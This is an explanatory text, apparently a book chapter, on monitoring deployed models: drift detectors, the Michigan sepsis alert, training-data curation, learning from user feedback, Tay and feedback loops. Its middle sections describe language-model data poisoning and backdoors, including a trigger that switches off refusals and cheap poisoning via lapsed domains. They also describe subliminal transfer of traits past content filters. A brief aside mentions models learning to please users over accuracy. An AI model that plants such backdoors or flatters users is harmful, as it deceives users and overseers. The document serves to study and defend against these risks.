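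False alarms become more common when a team watches many features. If the lender tests 300 features at the 5 per cent level, it can expect 15 alarms at every check even when nothing has changed. Dividing the level by 300 keeps the chance of any false alarm at a given check to at most 5 per cent. But a feature then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.017 per cent, so the test will miss more real changes. The lender could instead watch only the model's average score, but this can also miss changes, because du Pisanie and colleagues show that two features can move the score in opposite directions and leave the average almost unchanged.

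### An index of zero and twice the errors

Suppose interest rates rise after the lender has trained its model. The next 1,000 applicants have the same incomes, debts and payment records as before, so the shares in the three bands are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the index is exactly zero. More of these people will struggle to repay, however. (The figures are illustrative, and assume that the lender eventually learns the outcome for everyone.)

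| Score band | Applicants | Model's prediction | Wrong before | Wrong now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 500 | Repays | 20 | 60 |
| Medium risk | 300 | Repays | 30 | 105 |
| High risk | 200 | Defaults | 50 | 35 |
| All | 1,000 | | 100 | 200 |

The error rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. P(y | x) has changed but P(x) has not, so neither a stricter threshold nor a better test on the inputs would have helped. The lender can't see the change without learning who defaulted. Du Pisanie and colleagues similarly warn that the models banks use to collect overdue debts can look stable while inflation or interest rates reduce people's ability to pay.

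### Watching the errors

If labels are available, a team can monitor the model's mistakes directly. The drift detection method (DDM) tracks the error rate p over all n predictions so far and its standard error, s = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n). It stores p and s from when their sum was lowest. When p + s rises to the stored p plus twice the stored s, DDM issues a warning, and the team can start collecting examples for a new model. When p + s reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s, DDM declares drift.

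For a model that has made 1,000 predictions with a 10 per cent error rate, s is 0.95 percentage points, so DDM declares drift when p + s reaches about 12.8 per cent. If the true error rate then suddenly doubles to 20 per cent, DDM takes around 240 further predictions to detect the change. If the change comes after 10,000 predictions at 10 per cent, DDM takes around 640, because the recent results are averaged with a longer record of better ones.

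ADWIN, for adaptive windowing, deals with this by discarding old results. It keeps a window of recent outcomes and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part at many points. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part and reports a change. In its basic form, the difference has to exceed

ε = √( (1 ÷ 2m) × ln(4n ÷ δ) ), with 1 ÷ m = 1 ÷ n₀ + 1 ÷ n₁

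where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of outcomes in the older and newer parts, n is their total, and δ is the tolerated rate of false alarms. The cut-off falls as both parts grow, so the window gets long in quiet periods and short after a change. With δ at 5 per cent, detecting the same rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes roughly 1,600 new predictions after 1,000 old ones, but only about 730 after 10,000. This basic test is very cautious, and practical versions use a tighter limit. The surviving window also gives the team a rough idea of which data are recent enough for retraining.

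Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one artificial change at a random point in the second half. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. They scored the detectors on how many changes they caught within a time limit and how many of their alarms were correct. The table shows average ranks for sudden changes, where 1 is best. SEED also checks for differences within a window of recent errors, while ABCD(X) uses only the inputs.

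| Detector | One class becomes rarer | One class takes another's label | High values of a feature vanish | Features change places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 3.9 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| ADWIN | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| DDM | 6.0 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| ABCD(X) | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 1.0 |

ABCD(X) works without labels, and as expected it was close to the worst detector when labels changed, though it was the best when features changed places. It also did badly when high values of a feature vanished, which is a change in the inputs, so such detectors may miss some covariate shifts too. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes. DDM beat ADWIN when one class gradually became rarer, with an average rank of 4.7 against 6.8.

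These ranks may not apply to the lender. The experiment supplied the correct label immediately after every prediction, used a model that kept learning, and removed all seasonal patterns by shuffling the data.

### Late and missing labels

A bank that defines default as three missed payments within 12 months has to wait a year for complete results. If conditions change in January and the bank makes 1,000 loans a month, it will make about 12,000 loans with the old model before it has complete results for January's first borrowers. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Its measured error rate therefore covers only accepted applicants, and the bank cannot use it to tell whether the model has started rejecting reliable borrowers.

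The lender can use an earlier signal, such as a missed first payment, though the link between that signal and eventual default may change. If experts can judge cases immediately, a team can pay them to label a small random sample. Software can also monitor the model's predictions or the inputs. One detector in the comparison, STUDD, trains a second model to imitate the first and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse. It needs no labels because the second model learns from the first model's predictions. STUDD ranked second when high feature values were gradually lost, but its average rank was 9.6 when labels changed suddenly.

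### How fixed models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated 20,000 deployments to measure how models decay. For each one, they picked a random date, trained a model on the preceding year of data, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time. They divided the later mean squared error by the error at the time of training, so a result of 2 means the error doubled. They used a linear regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a neural network on 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 American airports, prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four hospital clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. All the models predicted well at first, and none of the datasets contained an abrupt change.

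Vela and colleagues found that quality fell over time in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, but they do not say how large a fall had to be to count. Also, 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or stocks, which tend to move together, so they do not all provide independent evidence.

On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear regression remained accurate. Some errors rose and fell on a yearly cycle even where the data had no obvious seasonal pattern. When a weather model was trained on three months of data instead of twelve, its errors followed the seasons more closely and reached higher peaks.

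A frozen model is a fixed function, so if P(x, y) stayed exactly the same, its expected error would too. A lasting rise in error must therefore come from some change in the data, even one too subtle to see in a graph of the outcomes. Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but does not fully explain. But they are right that the size of the drift is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. Some of their models stayed accurate for years while patient numbers fell and the weather changed with the seasons. A team that retrained at every such change would take on the risks of an update for no benefit.

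### The sepsis alert at Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had admitted its first Covid-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were complaining of too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other hospital groups. They compared the period three weeks before each group's first Covid case with the period three weeks after:

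| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the increase. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14 per cent. The other 410 alerts a day must be due to changes in who was admitted or how ill they were.

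Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the failure to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. This is plausible, since Covid also causes fever. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so their figures show a heavier burden on staff but not whether the model became less accurate. The model was also poor to begin with. On Michigan's data from 2018 and 2019, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct in independent testing. A monitor that checked only for change would not have detected this poor performance in 2019.

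A different sepsis model, for intensive care, provides more direct evidence of lost accuracy. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a version trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 and used on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 later patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had for patients from 2008 to 2010. Ward staff would find it hard to notice a loss of that size spread over most of a decade.

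### Changing questions to language models

Change is harder to detect with language models, because a conversation has no list of features to compare and often no single correct answer. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied prompts that people sent to OpenAI models through a free service between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained one copy of a smaller model on earlier prompts and answers, and another on data that also covered the test period. Both copies answered the same new prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

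The prompts had clearly changed. On a scale where 1 means that two collections of text are alike, earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average, compared with 0.96 for random samples. In a small set that the researchers read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and include more formatting instructions. But the effect on quality was modest. The older copy lost 44 per cent of comparisons, won 37 per cent and tied the rest.

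The study's average loss rate of 73 per cent comes mostly from comparisons between groups of users and between places. In those comparisons, the copy trained on other people's prompts lost about 88 per cent of the time and won at most 2 per cent. These results are surprisingly lopsided for copies of the same model, possibly because heavy users reuse templates, so near-copies of a test prompt may have been in the winning copy's training data. The results suggest that a model's performance may drop more when a new group of customers arrives than when a year passes.

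### Deciding what to do after an alarm

An alarm can come from an outside shock or a bug in the data software, but also from someone replacing the model or from the system's own decisions changing who applies. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that counts recent enquiries about a customer as a sign of risk. If a new company enters the market and checks everyone's credit record, every customer looks riskier to the model, though none has changed. The lender should then correct the count. The investigation should therefore start with the data pipeline, go on to the features and customer groups that moved, and end with the error rate on any recent labelled cases. If the error rate has not risen, the best response may be to record the change and keep watching.

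Recalibration adjusts the model's estimates without changing how it ranks applicants. It suits label shift particularly well. If defaults double from 10 to 20 per cent of borrowers, while defaulters and repayers each look the same as before, the odds of default go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, so the lender multiplies every applicant's odds by 2.25. The applicant whose risk was 40 per cent is now at 60 per cent. Like a new cut-off, this changes a single number and is easy to undo, but it can't correct for concept drift that affects some applicants more than others, as the strike did.

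Retraining can, if the lender has enough labelled cases from the new conditions and expects those conditions to last. Vela and colleagues note that automatic retraining also requires a reliable trigger, a dependable procedure and constant access to recent correct answers. Labels often arrive too late to meet the last requirement, so the lender may have to recalibrate first and retrain months later.

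If the errors are serious and none of this can happen quickly, the remaining option is to withdraw the model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* that hospitals set up a committee with expertise in both the system and its clinical use, and agree on a checklist and continuous monitoring with the developer. Michigan had such a committee, which could stop the alerts within weeks of the first Covid admission, and hospital staff could still look for sepsis without them. A lender that has replaced its loan officers with a model would need to keep a simple set of rules to fall back on, or a few people who can assess applications by hand.

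## Deciding what may enter the training set

A lender that retrains after an alarm still has to decide which new loans the model will learn from. For the January model, employees could open any of the 50,000 files, discard the ones with errors and argue over the doubtful ones. This is part of curation, which means collecting, filtering, labelling and weighting training data. When data keep arriving, people can no longer pick examples one by one, so they write rules for which ones to admit. Cursor's engineers, for example, can't read every request, but they can decide which kinds the Tab model should learn from.

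Spot checks are poor at finding a filter's rare mistakes. Suppose a company collects 10 million messages a day, of which 10,000 would teach its model something harmful. A filter that removes 99 per cent of the harmful messages and wrongly discards 1 per cent of the others will let in 100 harmful messages and throw away about 100,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of the admitted messages has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. The reviewer can learn more easily from the discarded messages, because nine in ten of them are harmless, which is obvious after reading a few.

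### Collection and consent

Developers often collect data from sources that other people can change. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, from which developers download the pictures later. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that the content at an address can change in the meantime, because the owner edits the page or the domain name lapses and somebody else buys it. The model may then learn from a picture that the list's compiler never checked. Carlini and colleagues estimated that buying lapsed domains to control 0.01 per cent of the images in some popular datasets would have cost about $60. A developer can detect such changes by storing a digital fingerprint of each file with the list, but the check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized photograph.

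When data comes from a product's own users, the developer knows which account sent a message but often doesn't know who was using the account. One person can run many accounts, and a few heavy users can supply much of a week's data.

Website owners can withdraw permission to use their text even when the text itself hasn't changed. They use a file named robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may collect. Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training sets. Within a year, new restrictions in these files had closed off about 5 per cent of the text in C4, one of the three sets, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. A rule that admits a newspaper's articles could therefore go against the newspaper's wishes within months. A developer who respects the restrictions will also end up with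 a larger share of text from less actively maintained sites.

Companies that train on chats set the terms themselves and revise them. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, with the setting on by default. It said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years, compared with 30 days for everyone else. Opting out excluded a user's chats from future training, but not from training already under way or models already finished. OpenAI's consumer products also used chats for training unless the user opted out. Neither company trained on business customers' data by default. By late 2026 a company's archive can hold chats collected under several versions of its terms, so the company needs to record which version applied to each chat.

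No developer can check by hand whether everyone who appears in the data has agreed to its use. A user who pastes in a colleague's e-mail can consent only for themselves. Training on the user's device can limit the problem. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies models small enough for a phone or laptop, so the user's messages never have to leave it. But the developer then can't inspect any of the data.

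### Duplicates, filters and labels

Duplicate removal stops one text from counting many times. To find near-copies, software can divide the number of short word sequences two texts share by the number that appear in either. If two complaints share 45 out of 50, the result is 0.9, and a rule with a limit of 0.8 keeps only one. Ten million messages make about 50 trillion pairs, so the software estimates the overlap from compact fingerprints and nobody reviews the pairs. If the lender receives 300 copies of the same template complaint, the rule keeps one. This is sensible if one person sent them all, but if 300 borrowers did, the lender loses the evidence that the problem is common.

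Filters then remove what the developer doesn't want, such as spam, abuse or private details, or keep only what looks useful. The research dataset WildFeedback keeps roughly 3 per cent of a larger collection of real conversations, according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026). It selects those with signs of feedback, such as a complaint or a request for a revision. A model trained on it learns from people who tell a chatbot what it did wrong, but learns little from people who give up and leave. Nobody can read the other 97 per cent to find out how those conversations differ.

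Models increasingly label the training data for other models. Kongsilp had a language model with 32 billion weights label 63,248 user reactions according to a written guide, then trained a much smaller model on the result. When the larger model labelled reactions it had written itself, it labelled about half of the politely unhappy ones and half of the sarcastic ones as approval. The smaller model learns such errors from the labels. A person can correct the guide and check a sample of labels, but the sample may contain too little sarcasm to show the problem.

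### Weighting and quarantine

Weighting determines how strongly each admitted example affects the model. If the lender counts the 1,000 loans from the month of the strike twice and 11,000 older loans once, that month's share of the training rises from 8 to 15 per cent. Developers can also set weights by accident. Kongsilp's model practises buying products in a simulated online shop, and in the early experiments each step of an attempt counted as a separate example. An attempt that ran to the 15-step limit counted five times as much as a three-step purchase. Untrained models hit that limit on about 80 per cent of their test tasks, so counting steps separately gave extra weight to the attempts most likely to have failed.

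Quarantine means holding new data back until the developer knows more about them. The lender can wait to see who repays, and a shop can wait to see whether the customer returns the product. The developer can also train a spare copy of the model on the held data and compare it with a reference version, which is a fixed, fully tested checkpoint. Quarantine works better if each item has a record of its provenance, meaning where it came from and what was done to it. But developers can't hold data for a week if their product must learn from fresh data every few hours, and testing the spare copy reveals a problem only if someone tries an input that triggers it.

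### A fixed number of planted documents

Data poisoning means deliberately planting examples in the training data to change what a model learns. An attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack.

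*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 joint study by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave larger models proportionally more clean text. In each training set they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If success had depended on the percentage of planted text, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 on the largest.

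Developers tend to express data quality as a percentage, but an admission rule that keeps contamination below 0.01 per cent can still let nearly 1,000 bad documents into a set of 10 million.

The study does not show that anyone can plant a dangerous behaviour in a current commercial model. In its summary, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which earlier work found harder to plant. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training set, and the backdoor would have to survive post-training. In smaller experiments with fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, including for a trigger that switched off refusals.

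It is also unclear how the result applies to a model that keeps learning. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data and found that the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had introduced it, and they do not know why. So 250 documents spread over a year of updates might have less effect than 250 in one training run, but developers would need to test this before relying on it.

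Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This argument is reasonable for a model trained once. But if a product updates every few hours, an attacker can see how the new version behaves and try again. Anthropic also says attackers' main difficulty has been getting material into a training set. A product that learns from its users makes this easier, since anyone with an account can supply data.

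### What content filters miss

Even a filter that works as intended can let through data that teach an unwanted behaviour. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats their basic experiment with two copies of one model. The researchers instruct one copy, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that refers to the trait, then train the other copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before the training.

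The filter in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rejected any answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, so a reviewer could read all 10,000 examples without finding any mention of an animal. Cloud and colleagues' explanation of the effect is that, because the student begins with the teacher's weights, an adjustment that makes its numbers more like the teacher's tends to make it more like the teacher in other ways too.

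Nief and colleagues doubt that this reliably passes on behaviour. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the added weights in low-rank adaptation, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions placed before the question. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers with the instructions used in training, but in 12.9 per cent without them.

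In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree on one point. They found the effect in a small model when they trained all of its weights. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights, training data or designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

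To find what carried the preference, they counted how often the teacher used each number, then replaced the numbers in another model's sequences with random draws at those frequencies. The random sequences still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in one family of models, and 5 to 36 per cent in another. The frequency of each number across the whole collection therefore carried part of the preference. A content filter that checks one example at a time can't detect this.

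Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait instead, which a test for the original trait can miss.

Most of these experiments use small models and harmless preferences, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in products. They do show that passing a content filter is weak evidence of what a dataset will teach, especially if the data was written by a model closely related to the one being trained. Training on machine-written text can also degrade a model over several generations. A developer who buys such text should find out which model wrote it, and should test the trained model's behaviour as well as read the data.

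### What a reply, a correction or silence can mean

Users' messages are attractive training data because they are free and concern real work. But people write them to get something done, and seldom to grade an answer. Someone who says nothing may be satisfied or may have given up. A correction may identify a mistake or add a requirement the user forgot to mention, and thanks may be for the result or for the effort.

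Kongsilp tried to separate these meanings with a second model that is given the user's reaction but not the work. Its output determines whether the shopping model learns from an attempt. The first version was trained on satisfaction labels from one dataset. The third version first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict.

| User's reaction | First version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
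| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Learns, full weight | Learns, full weight |
| "Ok, that works" | Learns, full weight | Learns, half weight |
| Next request, no comment | Sometimes learns, half weight | Learns nothing |
| "I guess that'll do" | Learns, full weight | Learns nothing |
| Thanks for trying, then leaves | Learns, full weight | Learns nothing |
| Silence | Learns nothing | Learns nothing |
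| "I said size 9" | Tries again | Tries again |

The stricter version is more cautious but discards useful data. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second version, but it recognised only 59 per cent of plain acceptances, down from 70 per cent.

A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose a loan officer asks an assistant for a letter of at most 200 words, then replies that it is too long, should sound warmer, and that she needs today's interest rate. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split such messages into parts and compare each with the original task. A "Fix" states a requirement that every valid answer must meet, such as the word limit. A "Spec" states a preference among valid answers, such as a warmer tone. A "Null" gives no reliable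 lesson about the task, as with the request for the interest rate.

In real conversations, the software classed about 19 per cent of the parts as Fix, 43 per cent as Spec and 38 per cent as Null. By this count, only about one part in five justifies a change to how the model behaves for everyone. If the lender's assistant treated every Spec as a Fix, one officer's preference for warm letters would affect letters that ought to be formal.

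Li and colleagues also found that simulated users give much clearer feedback than real ones. They had a language model judge whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it included an explanation of the problem. The feedback met all four conditions in 97.0 per cent of simulated tasks but only 50.4 per cent of real ones. Matching the two sets for type of task hardly narrowed the gap. Researchers often use simulated users because they are cheap and always available, but the results probably overstate how well a method would work on real conversations.

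### Three methods and their results

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid labels altogether through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own behaviour under better conditions. The method takes an answer the model gave, shows the same model the user's next message, and measures how this changes the probability of each word in the answer:

A = log( p(word | conversation, next message) ÷ p(word | conversation) )

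Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint cuts the probability of the first unwanted word from, say, 0.5 to 0.05, A is −2.3 and training makes that word less likely. If the user instead changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing.

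The researchers trained several models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, in which the original answers came from older OpenAI models. For one model, with 8 billion weights, they also tried 14,000 conversations drawn at random from the unfiltered collection.

| Test | Before | Filtered data | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
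| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and filtering helped on every test. The training method also matters. A smaller model rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval with self-distillation, but fell to 18.9 when the researchers trained it to imitate the answers in the same conversations. The drop is unsurprising, since users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of those conversations.

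Li and colleagues adapt self-distillation so that only the Fix parts change the model's default behaviour. A second set of added weights learns from the Spec parts and decides, for each new answer, whether to suggest a refinement or leave it alone. The researchers compared this with self-distillation on the whole message, using simulated feedback. The scores are averages on a benchmark for learning from feedback, named MemoryBench:

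| Model | Before | Whole message | Fix only | Fix and Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 55.9 |
| Ministral3-14B | 49.8 | 48.7 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Learning from the whole message barely helped one model and made the other slightly worse. Selective learning also helped with real feedback, raising the Ministral model's IFEval score by 3.8 points and its AlpacaEval score by 2.5. Without the examples that taught the second set of weights to do nothing, the IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6. However, the model being trained also does the sorting, so the developer defines Fix, Spec and Null but doesn't see most of the decisions.

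Both of these studies mainly measure one or two rounds of training. Kongsilp ran a longer test of nightly updates, with 127 simulated runs lasting up to a year. A small model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score in the shop rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, its score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. In the year-long runs, where the self-judging model also saw the user's reaction, the average score ended at 5.

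With the second version of the reaction reader, three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when the reader had misclassified one to three polite give-ups as successes. With the third version, four of five runs were at 53 to 60 on day 14 but had fallen to 9 to 22 by day 60, even though at most 10 per cent of their lessons were failed attempts. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The model was getting only about two lessons a day, but other runs had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer.

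Kongsilp then tried customer service tasks in which the customer couldn't see whether the agent had made the right change in the database. The reader correctly identified customers as thankful, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23 per cent to 4 per cent. It still fell to 13 per cent when conversations were selected by their true outcome instead. About three-quarters of those correct training examples came from airline tasks, so the model may have specialised in them at the expense of its other work.

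Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on unfiltered conversations with little harm. They used around 50,000 exchanges at once, which dilutes any single mistake, and their method can discourage parts of an answer that the user disliked. In Kongsilp's experiment, one bad lesson could ruin a run. The model sometimes had only one accepted attempt to learn from on its first night, and it learned mostly by imitating. Kongsilp's models were also very small, the users were simulated, and the main skill the models gained or lost in the shop was completing a purchase. Their decline is a warning for products that update every night without outside checks, though larger models may cope better.

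A lender could apply this by trusting a customer's thanks only when the customer could check the result. A borrower can tell whether a letter is polite but not whether the assistant calculated the early repayment fee correctly, so the lender would need to check the fee itself before training on the conversation. (Approval ratings have a further problem, since a model can learn to please users at the expense of being accurate.)

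None of the three methods can reliably detect users who want the model to misbehave. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish harmless from hostile feedback, and that people could exploit personalisation to steer a model gradually towards unsafe behaviour.

### What Tay learned and what it repeated

The best-known case of hostile users is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft had built it from filtered public data and material by writers, including improvisational comedians. The company advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and sexually offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. People often cite Tay as proof that a learning system will absorb whatever its users teach it.

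Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to. Many of its worst posts were slurs that users made it repeat and then shared as screenshots. These posts aren't evidence that Tay learned from users, because a chatbot with frozen weights could also repeat a sentence on command.

Other posts by Tay did more than repeat users' words. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay brought up Hitler unprompted. It may have picked this up from that day's conversations or from its original data, or the software may have assembled the reply from stored phrases. Microsoft never published enough about Tay's design to show which of these happened. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, who led the company's research division, wrote that Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay but had overlooked a specific weakness, which a group of users exploited in a coordinated attack. He didn't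 say whether the attack had changed the model.

The two explanations call for different fixes. Microsoft could have stopped the repetition by removing the command or screening Tay's posts before publication. If Tay had also learned from the abuse, neither change would have undone that learning, and engineers would have had to restore an earlier version or find and remove the messages responsible. Quarantining the first day's conversations would have prevented such learning, but it would not have stopped users from making Tay repeat slurs.

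## When a system's outputs shape its next training data

A lender's model helps produce the data it is later trained on, so that data can mislead the lender even if it keeps out hostile and faulty examples. The lender uses the model to decide who gets a loan, so it sees repayments only from people it accepted. Using the model also changes how people behave. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a risky-looking customer a higher interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. Other applicants may work out that closing a spare credit line improves their chances of getting a loan, and close one without becoming any more likely to repay.

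In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the data it later learns from, so data gathered after release are not an independent sample of the world. The effect may look like ordinary drift in monitoring, and retraining, the usual response to drift, can make it worse.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose the share of borrowers who default, in per cent, is 10 + eθ when the lender predicts θ. The number e measures how strongly the prediction affects borrowers, for example through the interest rate. At each retraining, the lender's new prediction is the default rate that its old prediction produced:

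θ(next) = 10 + e × θ(now)

| Retraining | Prediction if e = 0.5 | Prediction if e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |

When e is 0.5, each retraining halves the remaining distance to 20, where the prediction and the outcome agree. When e is 1.2, any rise in the prediction causes a larger rise in defaults, and the prediction passes 99 per cent at the sixth retraining. (A real lender would run out of customers first.)

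Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

ε < γ ÷ β

ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's weights. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A high γ means the error rises steeply as the weights move away from their best values. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the weights or the data change. For squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so the lender's predictions settle if e is between 0 and 1. Above the limit, retraining is not guaranteed to settle, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which it never does.

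The proof assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the lender uses it. But a real borrower who defaulted last year because of a high interest rate has a worse credit record this year, even if the lender has since gone back to January's model.

Feedback can also push the other way, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts a delay there. If e is −1.2 and the app starts with a forecast of 5 minutes, retraining on only the latest data gives forecasts of 4, 5.2, 3.8 and 5.5, and the swings keep widening. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds lets retraining settle in more cases. If the app averages all rounds equally, its forecasts are 4, 4.6 and 4.56, then settle at 4.55. For the lender with e at 1.2, averaging only slows the rise.

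A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Stable predictions can be accurate and still do harm. With e at 0.5, the lender correctly predicts that 20 per cent of borrowers will default, but half of those defaults would not have happened if it had predicted zero.

A stable model also does not necessarily have the lowest error, as an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues to loans shows. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another would default if the lender predicted 50 per cent for everyone. Each percentage point by which the lender raises or lowers a group's prediction then moves that group's default rate a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable prediction for the riskier group is 63.3 per cent, because exactly 63.3 per cent of the group then default. Predicting 70 per cent gives a slightly lower average squared error,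 0.230 compared with 0.232, although only 65 per cent default. The error falls because the prediction pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict but means that more of the riskier group default.

The stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, is close to the model with the lowest error when feedback is weak and the loss is sharply curved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where these conditions don't hold and retraining settles on the prediction with the highest error. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, says that methods for reaching stability may favour models with less varied data, which can increase bias.

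### Patrols that find crime where they look

A loop can arise even if nobody reacts to the prediction, because a system may collect data only where it sends people. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The paper's model has one officer and two areas. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

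If crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, early luck determines A's long-run share of patrols, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, B's share tends towards 100 per cent, but this can be extremely slow. A rough calculation from the same model suggests that, without early luck, B receives nine patrols in ten only after billions of crimes have been recorded there. Over any realistic period, luck therefore affects the shares more than a one-percentage-point difference in how often the officer finds crime.

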